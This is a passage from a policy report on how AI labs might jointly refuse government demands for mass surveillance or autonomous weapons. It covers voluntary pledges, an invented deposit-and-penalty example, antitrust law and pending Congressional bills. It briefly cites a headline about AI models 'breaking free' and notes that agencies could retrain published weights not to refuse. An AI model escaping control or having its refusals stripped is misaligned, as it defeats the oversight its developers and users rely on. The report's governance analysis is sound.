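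The main objection is that the accord is not legally binding and carries no penalty. Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, argued that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between labs would reduce the risks. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, doubted that the public should put "so much faith in self-policing" after the hacking incidents.

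The compliance scores support the critics. Companies kept only part of what they promised in 2023, judging by public evidence, and faced no formal consequences. An auditor with access to a company's files could learn much more than those researchers did. The benefit to the public will depend on whether auditors can publish their findings, and none of the December deadlines requires publication.

### When a government wants a forbidden use

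Suppose that a lab has ruled out using its models for mass surveillance, and its own government then demands that use. A signatory would want to know whether it must refuse, whether the other signatories will refuse too, and whom it should tell. The pledges give it very little help:

| Pledge | Companies | Who checks | Rule for a government demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House, 2023 | 16 | Nobody named | None |
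| Seoul, 2024 | 20 | Each company, with optional outside help | None |
| White House accord, 2026 | 6 | Auditors the companies hire, and board committees | None among the announced steps |
| Self-governing structure, 2026 | 6 working on versions | Undecided | No agreed text |
| Dumfries House, 2026 | At least 6 taking part | Nobody | None among the ten principles |

The Seoul text comes closest, because it makes no exception for states. If a lab decided that a model was too dangerous to deploy at all, its promise would cover government customers as well as private ones. However, the thresholds concern severe risks from the model, and a model that reliably sorts phone records might not cross any of them. The text also treats governments as partners, saying that companies should set their thresholds with input from "trusted actors", including their home governments where appropriate.

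This gap is understandable, since the pledges were written with dangerous models in mind rather than dangerous customers. One would also expect it when a government convenes the signatories.

The US government convened the American accord and is also a major customer of companies that signed it. Four of the six signatories, Google, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX (through xAI), were among the suppliers the Pentagon announced for its classified networks in May. *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reported in August that companies were discussing secret safety measures with the administration and pitching ideas to keep receiving federal contracts. A lab that sells to the government has reason to worry that an argument over surveillance could affect its sales, even if no official makes a threat.

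The Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, chairs the task force that agreed on the accord's deadlines with the companies. His office oversees the intelligence agencies, some of which use the labs' models. One of his vice chairs is Emil Michael, who negotiated with Anthropic for the Pentagon.

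## Writing a shared code for AI labs that face state demands

Labs that wanted to refuse a government's demands together would have to write new rules, and the older codes show where those rules are likely to fail. Almost every option has drawbacks, and US antitrust law hinders some of the most effective ones.

### What the labs promise

A commitment to follow a procedure when handling state demands would not keep a lab out of a surveillance programme. Yahoo searched every customer's email in 2015 and may still have complied with the Global Network Initiative's code. In Myanmar, Telenor refused to allow live interception, which it had ruled out, but handed over stored call records, for which it had only a procedure. Sanctions made that refusal easier, so the case is weak evidence that companies keep to absolute limits under pressure.

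Red lines are hard to keep, so a code can probably support only two or three. Each has to describe an act that an outsider could recognise. The Tech Accord's promise about "innocent" citizens fails that test. A more usable line on surveillance might read: "No signatory will supply a model to search records about more than 1,000 people in order to identify or follow individuals whom no court order names." An official and an assessor could both apply that rule to a purchase of phone location data. It would also block some searches that most people would welcome, such as one for a missing hiker's phone. The drafters would therefore need exceptions, which officials would try to stretch.

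The word "lawful" cannot replace such a description. The Institute for Human Rights and Business' *Anthropic's line in the sand* (2026) raises the problem of whose law counts and who interprets it, since a military is subject to both the laws of war and its own country's statutes.

Process commitments suit the more ordinary demands. The Global Network Initiative has worked out how its own would apply to AI services, and they would work for most police requests for chat logs. Police now sometimes have a prompt already and ask the company who wrote it. *Government Demands of Artificial Intelligence* (Abdalla, 2026) describes an American case in which investigators sought the identity of someone whose ChatGPT prompts they already knew. That request was narrow and concerned child safety, but police could use the same method to find everyone who asked a chatbot about a protest.

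Police can get only the data a company has kept. A code could therefore set a firm limit on how long labs store conversations, and labs could adopt it before any demand arrives.

### Who is bound

Polaroid's ban failed because its distributor sold the film anyway, and Yahoo's promises did not cover Alibaba, which ran its Chinese email service. The Global Network Initiative still asks companies only for "best efforts" with such partners, and AI labs depend heavily on theirs. Claude reached the Pentagon's classified networks through Palantir, and cloud companies host most labs' models.

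A stricter code would let a member sell through a reseller, contractor or cloud host only if that firm accepted the same red lines and told the assessor who the final customer was. The firm would also have to pass these terms on to anyone who bought its business. General Motors in South Africa and Telenor in Myanmar both sold their local businesses to buyers that were not bound by the seller's code. A cloud company that hosts several labs' models might refuse such terms, and the member would lose a way to reach customers. Applying the rule only to new contracts would make it easier to accept.

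### Who checks, and what the public learns

Under both older codes, companies paid the people who assessed them. A code for AI labs could instead have the labs pay the fees into one fund and have assessors assigned at random, as Anthropic has proposed for safety audits.

Security clearance is a harder problem. The Global Network Initiative's assessors could not see American national security orders, and an assessor without clearance could not read a classified AI contract either. Because the government grants and can withdraw clearances, it would have some control, as the customer, over who checked its supplier. An agency can also keep a cleared person out of a particular programme. Anthropic's facility clearance took 18 months, so assessors would need to be in place long before a dispute. Retired judges and former inspectors general who already hold clearances would be obvious candidates.

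Labs could ask for a contract term that lets the assessor read the contract and sample the records of how the customer used the model. If an agency refused the term, the assessor could report that it could not check that contract, unless the contract's existence was secret.

A code for AI labs could require the publication of details that the Global Network Initiative keeps private, such as the votes on each finding and each assessor's statement on whether it had seen enough information. The number of demands that crossed a red line would be more informative, but the US government might let labs report it only in wide ranges, as it did with surveillance orders in 2014.

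### Penalties, help and leaving

The Global Network Initiative's worst penalty is loss of membership, which does a company little harm. A lab code could instead require each member to pay a cash deposit and forfeit it after a breach. Courts usually refuse to enforce a contractual penalty far above the harm from a breach, so the drafters would have to base the size of the deposit on the other members' likely losses.

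Yahoo's rivals could not help it fight its secret case in 2008 because they did not know about it. Anthropic got help in 2026, but its supporters had to organise it in a hurry. Protect Democracy's *Safeguarding frontier AI labs' guardrails from government overreach* (2026) describes a court brief that the group filed for dozens of scientists at OpenAI and Google, and a letter in which more than 30 former defence officials and technology policy leaders asked Congress to step in. Microsoft also filed a brief for Anthropic, though the Institute for Human Rights and Business points out that it had its own reason to do so, since it builds Anthropic's technology into products it sells to the military. None of this help replaced lost revenue. A code could promise to pay a punished member's lawyers and cover part of its losses.

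Google and OpenAI dropped their military bans when it suited them. A shared code could require a lab to give six months' public notice before leaving and to keep to the red lines until the notice period ends. If a lab could resign overnight, a state could defeat the code with an ultimatum of a few days.

Members also need a plan for leaving a customer. Telenor had no exit plan before Myanmar's coup. A lab and a defence agency could agree in advance how the lab would withdraw a model, so that soldiers don't lose a tool in the middle of an operation.

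### An invented example with four labs

The size of the deposit depends on what a lab could gain by breaking the code. In an invented example, four labs could each supply a model for a surveillance programme. If all four refuse, each loses $50 million in cancelled business. If one supplies the model, it gains $200 million, and the government punishes the labs that refused, which lose $300 million each. A second lab that gives in gets $100 million.

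| Situation facing a lab | If it refuses | If it supplies | Gain from supplying |
|---|---|---|---|
| The other three refuse | −50 | +200 | 250 |
| One other lab already supplies | −300 | +100 | 400 |
| One other lab already supplies, and aid covers 200 of a refuser's loss | −100 | +100 | 200 |

A penalty above 250 makes the first defection unprofitable. But once one lab has supplied the model, a second lab gains 400 by following, so only a penalty above 400 will stop it. A code with a penalty of 260 would therefore hold only until one lab supplied the model. That lab might not have chosen to break the code, since the government could have used the Defense Production Act to compel it.

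Aid reduces the gain from following to 200. A penalty of 260 then deters both the first lab and the second. Three refusers would need 600 in aid between them, but the defector's penalty would supply only 260. To cover the other 340, each of the four labs would have to pay 85 into a fund beforehand.

Secrecy makes the penalty less effective. If a lab thinks there is only a 50% chance that anyone will discover a classified contract, its expected penalty is halved, so the penalty would have to exceed 500 to stop the first defection.

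A lab that considered only money would not sign, because supplying earns more than refusing in every row. A lab would sign only if its owners, staff or customers cared about the limit. Some staff evidently do. Fortune (2026) reports that nearly 900 people at Google and OpenAI signed the open letter against the Pentagon's terms. If supplying the model would cost a lab 100 in resignations and lost customers, the gain from defecting first would drop from 250 to 150.

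A lab may also hesitate to sign before its rivals do. If three labs have signed and the fourth has not, the fourth takes the contract and gains 200, while the three signatories lose 300 each. The code could avoid this with a clause that makes the red lines binding only after all four have signed, so that the first lab to sign takes no risk. But any one lab could then block the code by staying out. A threshold of three signatories avoids that problem, but it works only if the fourth lab's model is too weak for the job.

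The threshold should therefore depend on which models could replace a member's, and how soon. The Pentagon needed about seven months to replace Claude, so the drafters might require signatures from every lab whose model could take over within that time. Releasing every member as soon as one broke the code would be a mistake, because the government could then free them all by winning over a single lab.

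### A three-day ultimatum

In February 2026, Just Security's *Big Tech's Moment of Truth on AI Safety* urged the leading labs to reject the Pentagon's terms together. The labs had three days to do so and no procedure for acting jointly.

Suppose that four labs have since signed a code with red lines against mass domestic surveillance and weapons that choose human targets. At 9 a.m. on Monday a defence agency tells each of them to accept a lawful-use clause by 9 a.m. on Thursday or lose its contracts. The code might work like this:

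1. **Monday morning.** Sales staff may not answer. They pass the demand to a named executive, who asks the agency for the text, its legal basis and the name of the responsible official.
2. **Monday afternoon.** The lab notifies the code's secretariat that a demand touches a red line, leaving out prices and bids. If the demand is classified, only a cleared assessor may receive the notice.
3. **Monday evening.** Unless secrecy law prevents it, the secretariat tells every member that the clause is on the table. An official can no longer persuade a lab that nobody else has objected.
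4. **Tuesday.** The lab offers the agency all lawful uses except the two behind the red lines. It asks for 30 more days and offers to help the agency move to another supplier.
5. **Wednesday.** The agency proposes to prohibit only "intentional" mass surveillance. An assessor advises that this would allow the same search under a different stated purpose. The lab's board makes its own decision and records its reasons.
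6. **Thursday morning.** The lab refuses the clause and says so publicly, as far as the law allows.
7. **The next 60 days.** The fund helps any lab that the government punishes. Cleared assessors read all the members' new contracts, and a lab that accepted the clause loses its deposit.

Three days are enough for this only if the labs have already chosen the people and agreed on the wording. The check on contracts comes weeks later, so each lab has to refuse on Thursday without knowing whether a rival has secretly signed. In other cases, a lab might know that a rival has signed. In February 2026, Just Security noted reports that xAI had accepted classified use without restrictions before Anthropic's deadline. In the invented example, a lab that refused after such a deal would have lost 300 instead of 50.

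### When a joint refusal breaks antitrust law

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US law against cartels, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements under the "rule of reason", which weighs the benefits for competition against the harm. A few kinds are illegal "per se", whatever the justification. These can include group boycotts, in which competitors agree not to deal with someone. Madhavi Singh raised this risk about Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic gave more than 40 companies exclusive access to its Mythos model to find security flaws. Firms outside the group might claim that its members had shut them out.

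A lab can normally turn down a customer for its own reasons, but competitors that agree to turn one down together risk violating antitrust law. In *FTC v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Association* (1990), Washington lawyers whom the city paid to defend poor clients had agreed to take no new cases until it raised their fees. The Supreme Court held that this was illegal per se. AI labs would be asking for a limit on use rather than more money, which should help them. In *NAACP v. Claiborne Hardware* (1982), the Court protected a boycott of white-owned shops by black residents who wanted equal rights. But those residents, unlike AI labs, were not competing sellers. It is uncertain which case a court would follow.

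Good intentions may not make an agreement lawful, even under the rule of reason. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) discusses an engineers' association that defended its ban on competitive bidding on grounds of public safety, a defence the Supreme Court rejected. The main difficulty with a joint pause in AI development is that the verification, notices and penalties for cheating that make it effective also help to prove an illegal agreement. The same would be true of the deposit in the invented example and the Monday notices in the ultimatum. A company that loses an antitrust suit can owe three times the damage, and state attorneys general can sue even if federal officials do not.

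In September 2026, users in Florida and California filed an antitrust suit accusing Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX and Google of illegally agreeing to "pace the frontier", according to Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'*.

Some narrower forms of cooperation are safer:

- Each lab announces its own red lines and decides alone how to answer each demand. Without an agreement there is little for Section 1 to prohibit.
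- Labs lobby together for a law that limits the government's use of AI.
- Labs share information about security flaws and attempted misuse, but not about prices, bids or customers.
- A standards body defines terms such as "mass surveillance", and each lab chooses whether to use the definitions.
- Each lab signs a separate contract with the same auditor. Felstead thinks this arrangement would be easier to defend than a joint pact, though still risky if one lab's result restricted another lab's sales.

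Labs could also describe their plan to the Justice Department and ask for a business review letter stating whether the department intends to challenge the plan. During the Covid-19 pandemic, the department issued several such letters to medical suppliers that wanted to work together. Most of the antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a special exemption for AI safety, but many wanted guidance of this kind. Such a letter is a poor solution for a pact against government uses, because the labs would be asking one department for permission to refuse another. Even a favourable letter would not rule out a later lawsuit.

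An antitrust exemption from Congress would be more secure. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reports that senators had at one point secured a narrow one for AI companies in the annual defence bill. When labs later asked for a broad exemption so that they could slow development together, the Trump administration called the request "moat-digging", according to the title of Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) also dismissed the request as a ruse and preferred structured safety talks. Officials who distrust a joint slowdown would probably object even more to labs jointly refusing government contracts.

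### Where the comparison with older codes fails

About 350 American companies operated in South Africa, but only a handful of labs make the most capable AI models. Their executives can talk within hours, and a joint refusal would hurt the government more than a boycott by carmakers and soap companies hurt South Africa. But each defection also matters much more, officials can threaten each lab individually, and a court would look harder at an agreement that covered nearly the whole market.

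American labs would also be refusing their home state, which is both their customer and their regulator. But they have better courts than Yahoo had in China, so a legal fund would help them more than it would help a company in a repressive host state, as Anthropic's partial court victory suggests.

A lab may not know what an army does with its model on a classified network, whereas an inspector could see whether a South African canteen was segregated, and Yahoo knew whose emails it was handing over. The Council on Foreign Relations drew attention to OpenAI's statement that it could terminate its contract if the government broke the terms, but OpenAI would first have to find out about the breach. Gantt (2026), in *Anthropic's Red Lines Are No Substitute for Public Law*, adds that federal courts would be deeply reluctant to stop a president's use of AI in military operations. A code could require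 members to supply classified networks only through a cloud service they run, as OpenAI does. Some military users need a model that works offline, and they would have to go without or find another supplier.

Downloadable models are the hardest difference to deal with. Once a developer has published a model's weights, an agency can run it on its own computers and train it not to refuse, and the developer may never know. Polaroid had a similar problem with film. If the closed labs all refuse a government, the government can still use the best published model, so it loses only the difference in quality. A developer could write the red lines into its licence, but it would struggle to detect a breach or to sue an army over one. A code would be more credible if it stated that it did not control published models.

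### Should companies limit an elected government?

Gantt, a law student at Harvard, supports Anthropic's two red lines but does not think Anthropic should be the one to set them. Voters did not elect the company's managers and cannot remove them, and a new chief executive could quietly change the red lines. Gantt also argues that if the Pentagon had accepted Anthropic's terms, the public would hardly have noticed and Congress would have had less reason to act.

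A joint code makes the first of these objections stronger. Elected officials still decide when a single lab refuses, because the government can buy from another. A refusal by every capable lab comes close to the veto that Hegseth accused Anthropic of seeking. Supporters of joint refusal should take this objection seriously, because the labs' leverage comes from a shortage of suppliers, which also gives a few executives a great deal of political power.

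There are good replies to this objection. The government could still build its own model, pass a law, or try to compel the labs under the Defense Production Act. Voters also cannot judge a use that officials keep secret, such as the search of Yahoo's email. The Internet Governance Project, a research group at Georgia Tech, argues that companies often understand the risks of their systems better than governments do, and that the law should protect them from retaliation when they resist unreasonable demands. This argument is more persuasive for weapons than for surveillance, because a lab knows how often its model makes mistakes but has no special expertise in how much privacy citizens should give up for security.

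Gantt's fear that private limits reduce the pressure for legislation applies more to a secret contract than to a published code. In March 2026, during the dispute over Anthropic's terms, Democratic senators were drafting laws on the same two uses, according to Axios' *Dems drafting AI guardrails for autonomous weapons, domestic spying* (2026). But the Pentagon had already rejected the terms, so the episode does not show what would have happened had it agreed.

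The drafters could partly answer the democratic objection by lifting a red line once Congress passes a statute that names the use, limits it and provides oversight. Each lab would then decide for itself whether to allow that use. An agency's new interpretation of an old law would not be enough. The rule would suit surveillance well, since Amodei's main complaint was that existing law had not been written with AI in mind. It would have been a bad rule in apartheid South Africa, where most people could not vote for the parliament that made the laws.

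### Bills before Congress in late 2026

Unlike a private code, a law that limits the Pentagon itself would cover every supplier, including those that never signed the code, and any downloaded model that the Pentagon ran itself. Labs would not need an agreement with one another, so they would have little to fear from antitrust law.

Congress considered several such proposals in 2026:

| Proposal | Domestic surveillance | Autonomous weapons | Nuclear weapons |
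|---|---|---|---|
| Senator Slotkin's AI Guardrails Act, March | No AI spying on people in the United States without a legal reason | No killing without "appropriate levels of human judgment and supervision" | No launch or detonation by AI |
| Senator Gillibrand's Secure and Accountable Military AI Act, June | No mass surveillance with AI | No development of offensive fully autonomous weapons | No targeting or launch by AI |
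| Senate committee's draft defence bill, June | Less specific than the senators' own bills | Human supervision, a way to stop the weapon, and records of how it selected targets | No AI decision to launch or detonate |

The wording of Slotkin's limits comes from Responsible Statecraft, and the wording of Gillibrand's comes from her office's *Gillibrand Introduces Groundbreaking New Bill* (2026). Slotkin's surveillance clause has much the same weakness as a lawful-use clause, because officials who already have a legal basis for buying data could keep analysing it.

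The committee's text had the best chance of becoming law, because the defence bill passes every year and Republicans had accepted the language. It was also the most favourable to the Pentagon. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the draft largely endorses lethal autonomous weapons and urges the department to "maximize uses" of the technology. The draft might allow a weapon that chose its own targets if an operator could supervise and stop it. The office that would test such weapons faced a proposed budget cut of two-thirds. The draft might also leave Anthropic's objection on surveillance largely unanswered.

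Congress had not finished the bill by 10 November, when the Office of Senator Van Hollen (2026) wrote to congressional leaders who were preparing to reconcile the House's version with the Senate committee's.

Another Senate bill, which MeriTalk described alongside Slotkin's and Gillibrand's, would protect Pentagon personnel who report misuse of AI and give them confidential ways to report it. That could help a private code even if Congress passed none of the other limits. Employees exposed Polaroid's distributor, Yahoo's email search and Google's Dragonfly project. On a classified network, the people who work there may be the only ones who see a forbidden use.
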